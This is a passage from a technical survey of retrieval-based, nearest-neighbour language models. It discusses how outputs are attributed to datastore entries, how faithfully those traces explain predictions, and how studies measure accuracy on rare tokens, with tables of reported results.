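| Third | 220 | 1/3 | none |

The farthest entry gets a positive value because it would produce the right token if the other two were missing. The "199" entry gets a negative value because it prevents the farthest entry from producing that token when the closest one is absent. The three values add up to 1, the result of the full set.

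Computing Shapley values directly requires testing every subset of the entries, and the number of subsets doubles with each new entry. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that computes exact values for N entries in time proportional to N log N, for classifiers in which every neighbour's vote counts equally. TokenShapley uses a later algorithm for weighted votes, from *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Wang, Mittal and Jia, 2024). That algorithm's running time grows with N².

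In TokenShapley, an ordinary language model writes the answer, and a nearest-neighbour classifier is then used to find the context tokens that would best predict what the model wrote. This differs from a trace because the classifier doesn't help produce the answer, so the scores don't split up the model's own probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues tested the method mainly on whether it picks the passage that human annotators marked as the source. They compared it with an earlier method that matches the vectors of answer tokens to those of context tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent:

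| Dataset and model | TokenShapley | Vector matching, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | Vector matching, as originally published |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, Llama-3 | 92.5 | 83.9 | – |
| QuoteSum, Mistral | 92.2 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| QuoteSum, Yi | 91.3 | 75.6 | 89.2 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Llama-3 | 82.2 | 70.8 | – |
| Verifiability-Granular, Mistral | 84.8 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Yi | 84.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |

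Xiao and colleagues report that TokenShapley improves on the older method by 11–23%. That range matches its lead over their own rerun of the older method on the second dataset, which has only 197 examples. TokenShapley beats the older method's originally published scores by about 7 points on that dataset and about 2 points on QuoteSum.

ContextCite leaves out random sets of sentences and fits a simple model to the effect on the answer. It performed about as well as TokenShapley when both methods picked five sentences from a Wikipedia page as the source of an answer. TokenShapley scored 0.417 and ContextCite scored 0.412 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall.

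Xiao and colleagues measured influence on the model directly in a test on news summaries. They removed the sentences that each method had picked and recorded how far the log probability of the original summary fell. A larger fall means that the model relied more on those sentences. With Llama-3, the fall was 1.38 for ContextCite, 1.01 for TokenShapley and 0.72 for vector matching. ContextCite directly optimises this measure, which gives it an advantage in the test but also makes it the better choice for a user who wants to know what influenced the answer.

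One of their examples shows how the method can go wrong. Asked who had the most wins in the NFL, the model answered Tom Brady, with 220. TokenShapley gave its highest score, 16.8, to the sentence stating this, and its second-highest score, 2.83, to a sentence about Peyton Manning setting "the then-record for wins". Xiao and colleagues suspect that the Manning sentence was mistakenly ranked second because of its similar wording.

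### Attributing whole spans

Citing a source for every token is awkward because neighbouring words may draw on unrelated documents, and a reader would have to check a separate source for each word. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that copies longer stretches of text from one document and cites that document for the whole stretch.

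The system first uses the user's request to retrieve 40 passages from about 33 million Wikipedia passages, and builds a datastore from those 40 on the spot. Each passage has fewer than 200 tokens, so the datastore has fewer than 8,000 entries. At every step the system retrieves neighbours and mixes the two distributions as usual, but the mixing weight changes from token to token:

λ = 1 / (1 + exp((r − 0.3) / 0.1))

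Here r is the squared distance to the closest neighbour divided by the squared distance to the farthest. (Li and colleagues use λ for the base model's weight, so their formula is the reverse of this one.) If one neighbour is much closer than the rest, r is small and the system relies on retrieval. For example, λ is 0.73 when r is 0.2, and 0.12 when r is 0.5.

The system then picks a token from the mixed distribution. If λ is at least 0.5, it looks up the highest-weighted neighbour that holds this token and proposes the tokens that follow it in the document, up to a total of 64. It checks the proposed tokens in order and stops at the first one whose probability under the mixed distribution is too low compared with the top candidate's. It then discards the rest of the proposal and chooses the next token itself.

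The name comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up a large language model by having a small model draft several tokens and the large one check them all at once. Ordinary speculative decoding leaves the large model's output distribution unchanged, but here the draft comes from the corpus and the check is lenient, so copying changes the output.

Li and colleagues used a different level of leniency for each size of base model. In their test on writing short biographies, the results were:

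| Base model | Lowest acceptable probability, relative to the top candidate | Tokens copied from the corpus | Average length of a copied span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 1/4,000 | 95.5% | 27.9 tokens |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 1/400 | 53.9% | 10.6 tokens |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 1/40 | 58.6% | 7.0 tokens |

The smallest model's output is almost entirely copied, so it is easy to attribute. About four in ten of the largest model's tokens have no source. Across all tests, the copied share of the output ranged from 33.2% to 95.5%.

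Copying whole spans did little by itself to improve the quality of the text. When Li and colleagues added this step to a 7-billion-parameter system that already adjusted λ, its factual accuracy score on biographies stayed at 41.6. They kept the step because it makes consecutive tokens come from the same document. Adding the lenient check then raised the score to 46.8. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the complete system generated text 1.8 times as fast as the base model because it could accept several tokens in one step.

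On the biography test set, that system raised the 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy score from 34.2 to 41.6. Putting retrieved passages into the prompt gave 52.9, and combining the two methods gave 59.2. Li and colleagues caution that the output can still contain factual errors if the search returns the wrong passage or token. A citation in this system shows where the words came from, but does not establish that they are true of the person in question.

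### Finding, deleting and correcting entries

When a system writes a wrong word, someone can start looking for the cause with the trace. They can rank the neighbours that held the word by how much each contributed, then read the passages and check them for mistakes.

The evidence that tracing finds errors comes mainly from classifiers. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review, describes work in which nearest-neighbour explanations identified mislabelled training examples. In *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, Wang and Jia (2023) adjusted the Shapley calculation to use the proportion of neighbours with the correct label. Their version found mislabelled examples better than the original on most datasets.

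Overall scores are a poor way to detect bad entries in a datastore. Ye and colleagues deliberately scrambled 20% of the pairs in Tram's datastore so that keys no longer matched their tokens, and the BLEU score fell by only about half a point on both the Java dataset and the first Python dataset. They present this small drop as a sign of robustness, which it also is.

Once someone has found a bad or unwanted entry, they can delete it without retraining the model. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained the base model only on public-domain text and permissively licensed code. They kept copyrighted text in the datastore so that its owners could have it removed.

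To test removal, they measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels, using one datastore that included the other six and one that included none of the seven. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them, and 17.4 for the base model alone. Deleting the novels therefore removed about four fifths of the benefit of retrieval, and the remaining fifth came from other books.

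The traces in this experiment were easy to interpret. For example, the target "Azkaban" came from a passage about a mass prison breakout in the sixth novel, and its top neighbour was a passage from the fourth novel in which a character describes being sent to Azkaban.

Min and colleagues point out that data deleted from the datastore can't contribute to later predictions through it. But the base model may still have learned from that data. In the original 2019 experiment on WikiText-103, the datastore held the base model's own training text, so deleting an entry would not have removed what the model had learned from it.

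Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) measured this problem with company emails in *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model on the emails, gave it a datastore of the same emails, and extracted 54 phone numbers, email addresses and web links. When they replaced such details in the datastore but still computed queries with a model fine-tuned on the original emails, they could recover 16 to 23 of them, depending on the replacement text. They recovered none when they also fine-tuned the models on cleaned emails. Perplexity rose only slightly, from 16.12 to between 16.38 and 16.83.

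Wang, Wei and colleagues (2021) studied translation systems that learn from human translators' corrections by storing each corrected sentence (*Non-Parametric Online Learning from Human Feedback for Neural Machine Translation*). They note that with the standard method, translators have to correct the same mistake repeatedly before the system has enough examples to change its output.

A correction can fail because λ limits how much the neighbours contribute to the final probability. With λ = 0.25, they add at most 0.25 to the corrected token's probability, even if they all hold that token. The base model's probabilities are multiplied by 0.75, so if it gives the wrong token more than 1/3 and the corrected token almost nothing, the wrong token remains more likely. Adding more entries cannot change this while λ stays fixed.

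Wang and colleagues added a second nearest-neighbour lookup that sets λ for each token according to how useful retrieval had been in similar situations. On medical documents, with reference translations used in place of human corrections, the base model averaged 41.6 BLEU, standard retrieval 43.1, and retrieval with a per-token λ 46.4.

### Crediting sources

Because the neighbours' contributions add up exactly, a system can total them by document or by author over a whole text. Min and colleagues suggest that data owners could receive credit, or even payment, each time their text contributes to a prediction. They add that using copyrighted text would still require permission where attribution alone isn't enough. Wang, Mittal and Jia list dividing profits among data providers as a standard use of Shapley values.

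The choice of measure would affect what people get paid. Suppose the owner of the Mahler sentence stores a second, identical copy. The two copies together would contribute 0.131 to the probability of "Carmen", up from 0.089 for one, so payment by share would reward the owner for duplicating text. If payment were based on the effect of deleting each entry separately, each copy would earn about 0.025, and the pair would earn slightly less than the 0.052 that the single sentence earned.

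## How far the trace explains the output

A trace records the last step of the calculation exactly. Saying that it makes a system interpretable is a stronger claim, because it implies that reading the neighbours shows why the system wrote one word rather than another. Whether it does depends on how much the neighbours contributed to the output, and on whether different neighbours would have led to a different word.

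### The base model's part

The neighbours add at most λ to a token's final probability P, so the retrieval share is at most λ/P. If λ = 0.25 and P = 0.9, at least 72% of the probability comes from the base model. This maximum share falls as P rises, so the trace can explain less of the system's more confident predictions.

A retrieved passage can closely match the text and still explain only part of the output. In one example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the text mentions the band U2's "PopMart Tour of 1997—" and the target is "1998". The top neighbour, with a weight of 0.936, is a passage about the same tour with the same dates. But "1998" was already the base model's most likely token, with a probability of 0.503. With λ = 0.25, retrieval raised the probability to 0.617, and 61% of that still comes from the base model.

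A display could print the base model's share next to the neighbours so that readers don't credit them with the whole output, but no stored examples would explain that share. Raising λ reduces the base model's share but can lower accuracy. In *Interpretability for Language Learners Using Example-Based Grammatical Error Correction*, Kaneko, Takase and colleagues (2022) built a nearest-neighbour system that corrects learners' sentences and shows a stored correction beside each of its own. They set λ to 0.5 to get both accuracy and interpretability. Accuracy was lower on every development set at λ = 1 than at 0.5 or below.

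### Why those neighbours are close

A neighbour's weight depends on the distance between two lists of 1,024 numbers, and the trace doesn't show what those numbers represent. Two contexts may be close because they share a subject, a grammatical structure, or some feature that no reader would think of.

Shared wording seems to account for only a small part of the gain from retrieval. Khandelwal and colleagues mixed the base model with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences. This improved perplexity by only 0.2, compared with 1.9 for retrieval.

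The mushroom example shows how hard it is to tell why the system matched a passage. The text describes a species called *Mycena maculata* and breaks off at "In age, it", where the target is "develops". The closest stored passage describes a morel and ends "At maturity, it". The next two passages have almost the same weight but don't mention age, so the similar phrases about ageing may not explain the match. All three passages describe fungi and end with "it", which may have been enough.

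Readers can test a guess like this by replacing "In age" with another phrase, computing a new query and checking whether the morel passage still ranks as highly. This takes one pass through the model and one search. There is also some evidence that the vectors capture relevant similarities. Kaneko and colleagues found that their system's neighbours involved the same correction, and the same type of error, more often than examples chosen by two other search methods. But this pattern was measured across whole test sets and doesn't establish why any particular example matched.

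### What a short list leaves out

A short list of neighbours can also leave out most of the retrieval distribution. In the mushroom example, the four that Khandelwal and colleagues print have only about 11% of the total weight. The other 1,020 share the remaining 89%, averaging less than 0.001 each.

This matters less for the word "develops" itself. Its retrieval probability is 0.031, the same as the weight of the morel passage, so that one passage supplies practically all of it. But the list doesn't show why "develops" ranked above other words. It had the highest retrieval probability with only 3% of the weight, so the rest must have been split among more than thirty other tokens, and the list shows only three of them. To explain why one word ranked above another, a reader needs the total weight for each.

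Using fewer neighbours helps. Tram retrieves only 16, so a display could show them all. But showing only the closest neighbour can still mislead the reader. Kaneko and colleagues also retrieved 16 neighbours and showed learners the closest one. They set the temperature to 1,000, so a neighbour had to be about 700 units farther away than another to get half its weight. The displayed example may therefore have contributed little more than each of the other fifteen. If all 16 had equal weights, it would have contributed about 3% of the final probability.

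### When the datastore is also the training text

In the original experiment on WikiText-103, deleting an entry would not have removed its effect on the base model's weights, and the trace doesn't measure that effect. The model also uses those weights to compute the keys and the query, so a training example can affect which neighbours the system finds even when it isn't one of them.

Training on an unusual passage may change the weights only slightly. The Anzac Day passage has a near-duplicate in the training text, but the base model gave "honour" a probability of only 0.025. Almost all of the system's information about how that sentence continued came from the stored copy. For "1998", though, the base model may well have learned the tour dates from the same passage that was retrieved as the top neighbour, and the trace can't show whether it did.

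A system can avoid the problem by keeping the training text and the datastore separate, as Min and colleagues did with copyrighted novels. A stored passage can then affect the output only through the lookup.

### How much of the benefit needs stored examples

Xu and colleagues investigated why retrieval improves predictions even when the datastore holds only text that the base model was trained on. They removed the datastore and put a second output layer in its place, with one trained vector for each of the 33,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This layer read the same vector that had served as the query, taken from before the last feed-forward network. They trained only the new layer, kept all other weights fixed, and mixed its predictions with the base model's as if they had come from neighbours. The table also includes several of their other experiments on WikiText-103:

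| Added to the base model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.750 |
| Second output layer, reading the same vector as the first | 20.694 |
| Second output layer, reading the query vector | 20.353 |
| Retrieval, exact search | 19.735 |
| Retrieval, approximate search | 19.174 |
| Retrieval, approximate search, best similarity measure | 19.095 |
| Copy of the model trained until it had nearly memorised the text | 21.732 |
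| Second model trained from a different random start | 18.941 |

A layer with no stored examples achieved more than half of the improvement. Xu and colleagues report 55%, while the figures in the table give 53% or 54%, depending on the similarity measure. On its own, the new layer was worse than the base model, with a perplexity of 22.584. The benefit came from combining two predictions that use vectors from different points in the network.

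The other half of the improvement seems to need the examples. Perplexity fell almost in a straight line as the datastore grew, and it was still falling when 90% of the entries were in place. Giving the new layer up to nine vectors per token didn't help. Memorising the text in the model's weights didn't replace the datastore either, as Khandelwal and colleagues had also found.

To test whether the base model's last layer is too limited to make such predictions, *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training* (2023) projected the retrieval system's predictions onto what that layer can express. The projected predictions had a perplexity of 16.76, compared with 16.92 for retrieval and 20.13 for the base model. This suggests that the last layer could have made predictions this good, but ordinary training failed to find them. The datastore is still needed, because the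 projection starts from the retrieval system's predictions.

These results make it harder to treat the neighbours as the reason for an output. When retrieval changes a word, the trace correctly identifies the entries that supplied the extra probability, but the change may not have depended on what those passages contained. A second output layer might have made the same change without any passages, because the information was already in the query vector. A second model, which also stores no examples, improved perplexity more than retrieval did. A large gain from retrieval is therefore weak evidence that the stored text mattered.

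This argument is limited because the figures are averages over all tokens and don't show which predictions the second layer got right. That layer probably wouldn't have given "honour" a probability anywhere near 0.995. Three models plus retrieval also did better than four models without it, so retrieval contributed something that an extra model didn't. The neighbours are most convincing as a reason for a prediction when one passage has nearly all the weight and the base model gave the word a low probability. They are least convincing when many passages have small weights, since removing any one of them would have little effect.

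Approximate search gave better predictions than exact search, so the neighbours that predict best aren't always the stored contexts most similar to the text. The temperature explained part of this gap. After Xu and colleagues tuned it, exact distances worked better than approximate ones on the full datastore, but the exact set of neighbours was still slightly worse than the approximate set. Approximate neighbours helped most with longer tokens and tokens that occur in many different contexts, while predictable tokens like "Jersey" did better with exact neighbours.

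The passages listed in a trace depend partly on how the search index groups and compresses the keys. A rebuilt index could return different passages for the same text, even if the model stays the same.

### Copying from retrieved text

Retrieved text clearly matters when the system copies it. Norlund, Doostmohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Generalization Ability of Retrieval-Enhanced Transformers*, studied RETRO, a model that retrieves whole stretches of text and processes them inside the network. After every 64 tokens, their version searched a database for the two stretches most similar to those tokens, and used both, along with the text that followed each, to predict the next 64.

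Switching retrieval on lowered the model's average loss (the negative log-probability of the target) by 11%. The reduction was 42% for GitHub code but only 3% for Wikipedia. The researchers then sorted the target tokens by overlap, the number of consecutive tokens, ending with the target, that also appeared together in a retrieved stretch of text.

For targets that didn't appear in the retrieved text, retrieval did slightly more harm than good. It helped on average at every level of overlap above zero, and it almost never hurt when three or more tokens overlapped. With five overlapping tokens, the loss was 6% of what it was with no overlap. Norlund and colleagues conclude that the gains come almost entirely from copying.

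The sorting can't fully separate copying from other kinds of help. A retrieved passage on the right subject will often contain the target word, even if the network mainly uses the passage to work out what the text is about. Copying is the more natural explanation for the longer overlaps. The study was also limited in scale. Its database was about 2.5% the size of the original, and the model without retrieval was the same network with a part removed, because training a separate one was too expensive.

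This result doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on the second output layer, because the two studies measured different things. In a nearest-neighbour language model, a target token that no neighbour holds always loses probability, so only tokens that appear among the neighbours can gain. Xu and colleagues showed that another mechanism could produce much of the same gain. Norlund and colleagues showed which tokens gain in a system that reads the retrieved text, but they didn't try replacing that text with a trained layer.

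A trace deserves more trust when the output and a neighbour share a whole phrase, because the reader can see what the system may have copied. When they share only the next token, the connection depends on the distance between two vectors.

### Supporting a statement and causing it

People who ask for the source of a model's statement may want evidence that it is true or an explanation of what made the model produce it. A passage can support a statement without having influenced the model, or influence the model without supporting the statement. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured both support and influence for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5,415 facts, such as the city where a company was founded.

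TrackStar compares gradients, which describe how training on a piece of text would change the model's weights. A passage scores highly if training on it would change the weights in much the same direction as training on the fact being traced. The TrackStar paper compares the method with BM25, a standard search method based on matching words, and with Gecko, which compares vectors representing the meaning of texts.

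Support is the average of 1/r over the facts, where r is the position of the first retrieved passage that states the fact, so a perfect score is 1. Influence is the rise in the probability of the correct answer after the finished model is trained for one more step on a retrieved passage. The searches covered 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, then all 365 million passages of C4, the web corpus used to train the model.

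| Passages chosen by | Support, Wikipedia | Influence, Wikipedia | Support, C4 | Influence, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.641 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.601 | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.346 | +2.11% |
| Known supporting sentences | – | +0.52% | – | – |

The ordinary search methods were much better than TrackStar at finding text that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved influenced the model at least twice as much. Even sentences known to state the fact influenced the model less than TrackStar's passages.

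Some of the influential passages would be strange sources to cite for the model's answers. When the model correctly completed a sentence placing the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, the top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. When it answered "Addis Ababa" for the Ethiopian name Alemayehu Shumye, the top passage was a biography of a professor in California whose first name is also Alemayehu. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model may guess from associations such as those between names and nationalities. Other results were probably noise, like a comics podcast for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit.

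Training a finished model for one more step on a passage only approximates the passage's effect during the original training. The model may have learned a common fact so early that more text about it has little effect. In larger models trained for longer, TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often, so the gap narrowed.

A neighbour in a token-level trace added directly to the probability of a token as the model generated it, but that doesn't make the neighbour evidence for what the output says. The morel passage supplied the word "develops" for a sentence about *Mycena maculata*, though it contains no information about that species. A neighbour's weight also doesn't measure how much it influenced the model during training.

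*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that looks for sources after the model has finished writing. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for word-for-word matches with the response, keeps the matches made up of the least common words, and shows up to ten documents for each. Tracing a typical response takes about four and a half seconds.

The search runs after the model has responded, so its results can't have affected the response. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the output, supporting evidence, or citations. In one of their examples, the model solves a competition problem, and the line calculating that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10 appears word for word in its training data. Users can't tell from the match whether the model remembered the line or worked it out.

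Their tests of the tool measured relevance instead. GPT-4o rated documents on a scale from 0 to 3, and in the final version the first document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50. Relevance ratings can show that a document is worth reading, but not that it influenced the model.

Later work found other weaknesses in word-for-word matching. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not occur in full anywhere in the training data. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did poorly on code snippets longer than 15 tokens after the researchers renamed the variables, because each new name broke up a match.

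The matches may also fall outside the part of the response that the user wants to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to a model's moral judgements and found that 86% of the copied tokens were in its written reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in the decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains much of the difference, but the trace still gives little help to a user who wants to know where the decision came from.

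The entries in a token-level trace took part in producing the output, which is an advantage over OLMoTrace and TrackStar. But the trace covers only the datastore's contribution, while those tools can search everything the model learned from.

### Evidence from human readers

Tram's human evaluation measured the quality of its summaries. Raters gave its Java summaries 3.83 on a five-point scale for similarity to the human-written version, 3.89 for relevance and 4.23 for fluency. The base model scored 3.62, 3.64 and 4.10. On the second Python dataset, Tram was ahead by between 0.11 and 0.20 points. These improvements are modest, and a system that hid its neighbours could have earned the same scores, so they don't show how well the neighbours explain the output.

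The case for interpretability rests on the printed examples, and one of them shows retrieval results for the wrong word. For a C function that removes system entries for a network interface, Tram wrote "Remove soft interface specific sysfs entries", which matches the human-written summary exactly. The base model wrote "mesh interface-related" instead of "soft interface specific". Ye and colleagues show the retrieval results for "interface", which got 0.82, ahead of "portal" with 0.11, but the base model's summary also contains "interface". Retrieval may have changed "mesh" to "soft", but the example doesn't include the results for that step.

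Kaneko and colleagues took 330 pairs of sentences from four test sets, showed annotators each correction with a stored example, and asked whether the example was useful for understanding the correction or deciding what to do with it. The annotators found 68.8% of the system's own neighbours useful, compared with 52.4% of examples chosen by BERT, a separate language model, and 28.8% of examples that merely contained the same correction.

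This is the best available evidence that neighbours are worth showing. People most liked the examples that the system had used, so the more faithful display was also the more plausible one here. But the study measured whether examples seemed useful, not whether people accepted more of the right corrections and rejected more of the wrong ones, so an example that made a wrong correction look right could have counted as a success.

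Kaneko and colleagues argue that a figure above 50% means examples are better than no examples, but this doesn't follow, because nobody in the study worked without them. Only three annotators took part, and each judged different examples, so the results don't show how far people agree. All three had at least intermediate English, and beginners might have reacted differently.

Retrieval sometimes causes wrong corrections, so it matters how people respond to them. On one test set, retrieval raised the accuracy score for preposition errors from 40.9 to 44.6 but lowered the score for adjective-form errors, such as "please" for "pleased", from 54.5 to 38.4. The datastore held about 115,000 preposition corrections and only 2,000 adjective-form corrections. Learners would see a stored example in both cases and would need to notice when it was a poor match.

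In *A Closer Look at k-Nearest Neighbors Grammatical Error Correction*, Vasselli and Watanabe (2023) repeated the approach with other base models and with datastores of artificial errors. Their strongest model gained little from retrieval. With human-written examples, its score fell from 62.11 to 61.73 on one test set and rose from 51.73 to 53.76 on another.

To check whether artificial examples were still interpretable, they printed the neighbours for one sentence and left a larger study to future work. The system changed "invention" to "inventions" in that sentence, and the neighbour it displayed was a sentence about Bitcoin that already had "inventions" before correction. A learner would see the plural used properly, but not the mistake being fixed. This can easily happen because the lookup predicts the next word of the corrected sentence and has no separate step for matching errors.

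### An experiment that would test the claim

Grammar correction would be a good setting for a better test, because each correction is right or wrong and learners have to decide whether to accept it. Researchers could show groups of learners the same corrections with no examples, with the system's real neighbours, or with examples chosen by BERT. They would then measure how often each group decides correctly, separately for right and wrong corrections. If examples made learners accept more of both, they would be increasing learners' trust in the system without helping them tell right corrections from wrong ones.

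Another group of learners could see corrections from a system that uses a second output layer instead of a datastore, along with similar sentences that the researchers looked up afterwards and that played no part in the corrections. If those sentences helped learners just as much, the benefit would come from seeing similar sentences, not from tracing the output. The two systems would need to be about equally accurate for this comparison to be fair.

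A separate task would test whether people understand the system. Participants would see an output word and its neighbours, and say whether the system would have written the same word without retrieval. Researchers can check the answer by setting λ to 0. Retrieval should have changed the word in half of the cases, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. To detect a rise from 50% to 60% reliably, each group would need to make about 400 independent judgements, not many more than the 330 that Kaneko and colleagues collected for each method.

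Some participants should see only the neighbours, as in Tram's display, and others should also see λ and the base model's probabilities for the leading words. People could work out the answer from the second display, so a high score there would mainly show that they can read it. The display with neighbours alone is the harder test. If people did no better than chance on it, they could not tell from a list such as "cos, tangent, sin, hyperbolic" whether retrieval was the reason for "cos".

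## How accuracy on rare tokens is measured

Testing whether retrieval helps with rare tokens requires defining "rare" and choosing how to score predictions. Studies differ on both, so their results can conflict even when none contains a mistake.

### Which tokens are rare

A token is rare only relative to a corpus. Nishida and colleagues counted each token in their datastore of 117 million tokens and in OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that OpenAI used to train their base model. The first count is the number of entries the search could find for the token. The second shows roughly how often the base model saw the token in training. "Intoxicated" has only five entries in the datastore, but the base model gave it an average probability of 0.52 in the test text, so it had evidently learned to predict the word well. The two counts are the same only when the datastore holds exactly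 the base model's training text.

How often a rare token appears in training depends heavily on the size of the training text. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a token occurring once in WikiText-103 would occur about 1,660 times in 200 billion tokens of training text if its relative frequency stayed the same.

Researchers also have to decide which part of the text must be rare. In the Anzac Day example, the context is unusual but the target token, "honour", is an ordinary word. Liu and Kim sorted whole sentences by the mean frequency of their content words, with means below 1,000 counted as low-frequency and means above 10,000 as high-frequency. One very common word can raise the mean enough to make a sentence with several rare words count as high-frequency. For example, content words that occur 50, 50 and 40,000 times have a mean of about 13,400. *LongTail-Swap*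 (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well models use rare words, avoids this problem in one of its tasks by sorting each pair of words by the frequency of the rarer word.

Studies also differ in the unit they measure. Nishida and colleagues studied subword tokens, so their results don't directly apply to whole words. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (Chung and Kim, 2025) scored whole words by summing the negative log-probabilities of their subword tokens. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) counted "walks", "walked" and "walking" separately, so an unusual form of a familiar verb can count as rare.

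Finally, there is the threshold. Converting the limits to occurrences per million shows how far apart they are:

| Study | What they counted | Corpus | Upper limit for "rare" | Per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Summary tokens | Java training summaries, about 1.2 million tokens | 100 | 81 |
| Liu and Kim, smaller model | Mean of a sentence's content words | Training text, 50 million words | 1,000 | 20 |
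| Algayres and colleagues, smaller corpus | Nouns and verbs | Training text, 10 million words | 100 | 10 |
| Nishida and colleagues | Subword tokens | Datastore, 117 million tokens | 1,000 | 9 |
| White and Arase | Each content word | An outside word list | – | 1.6 |

At the same relative frequency, a token that occurs once in the Java summaries would have about 94 entries in Nishida and colleagues' datastore. A token that occurs 100 times would have about 9,400, far above their limit.

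Relative frequency alone isn't enough either. Algayres and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when the words had occurred equally often in both corpora. The surrounding text presumably helps a model learn more from each occurrence.

Some studies give examples of rare tokens that exceed their own frequency threshold. *Retrieval-Augmented Code Review Comment Generation* (Hong and Baik, 2025) defines low-frequency tokens as those that occur at most 100 times in the training comments, but its examples include "try-with-resources", which occurs 279 times, and "Also", which occurs 7,476 times.

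### Averages over all tokens

The log-loss of a target token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave it. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.5 gives a log-loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. Perplexity is calculated from the average log-loss, so common tokens dominate it.

Average loss can hide worse predictions of rare words. Chung and Kim trained models with vocabularies of 24,000 to 196,000 tokens on the same data. From the smallest vocabulary to the largest, the average log-loss fell slightly, from 3.179 to 3.136 nats, but the loss on the rarest 20,000 words rose from 11.183 to 13.399 nats. The typical probability of a rare word therefore fell to about a ninth of what it had been. This had little effect on the average because the 2,500 most frequent words accounted for nearly 75% of the total loss. Similarly, *Paloma*,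 a 2023 benchmark, attributes about half of the total loss to 5% of the vocabulary. Each prediction of a rare token adds more loss, but there are too few of them to affect the total much.

In *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023), retrieval raised the probability of 42% of target tokens, close to He and colleagues' figure. Such percentages don't show how much the probabilities changed or which tokens were rare.

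### Averages by frequency band

The obvious remedy is to sort the target tokens into frequency bands and average within each band. Nishida and colleagues averaged the raw probabilities. The result is easy to interpret, but this average gives little weight to changes among small probabilities. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes it a hundred times as likely but adds only 0.0099 to the total, about a tenth of what is lost when another token's probability falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

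Mean probability also rewards overconfidence. Suppose the next word is "sat" with probability 0.6 and "lay" with probability 0.4. A model that assigns these probabilities has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it instead assigns probability 1 to "sat", its expected score rises to 0.6. A model that always did this would give zero probability to most rare tokens, since they are seldom the most likely choice.

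A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true beliefs as probabilities gives the best expected score. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that the logarithmic score is essentially the only proper rule based solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. Other proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, so *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score.

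Jaiswal and colleagues report log-loss separately for ten bands of token frequency. Their network, which gives every layer direct access to the identity of each input token, lowered the loss by 0.704 nats in the rarest band and by 0.068 in the most common one. The typical probability of a rare token therefore doubled, while that of a common token rose by about 7%. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead reports mean confidence, which was 0.675 for tokens with 10 to 100 occurrences and 0.883 for those with more than 100,000. Mean confidence was clearly higher for the more common tokens, but a mean of 0.675 could come from moderate confidence throughout or from a mixture of values near one and near zero.

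When researchers calculate mean probability or log-loss by frequency band, the rare band includes only positions whose target token is rare. It leaves out positions where the model expected a rare token but the target was not rare. A model could therefore improve its rare-band scores just by raising the probability of all rare tokens at every position. Its scores in the common bands would get worse, so a study needs to report those as well.

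Another check compares the average probability a model gives a token across all positions with how often that token occurs. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) applied this check to a small model trained on artificial data. With one setting of Adam, a standard training method, the model typically gave rare tokens an average probability about one-fifteenth of their actual frequency. With another setting, any bias was too small to detect. If a base model has a bias like this, raising the probabilities of all rare tokens could improve its predictions.

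### When mean probability and log-loss disagree

Suppose a rare token is the target twice in a test text. The first time, the base model predicts it well and the search misses it. The second time, the base model gives it almost no probability, but the search finds it. With λ = 0.25, the results are:

| | Base probability | Retrieval probability | Mixture | Base log-loss | Mixture log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
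| First occurrence | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Second occurrence | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0501 | 9.21 | 2.99 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 4.86 | 1.90 |

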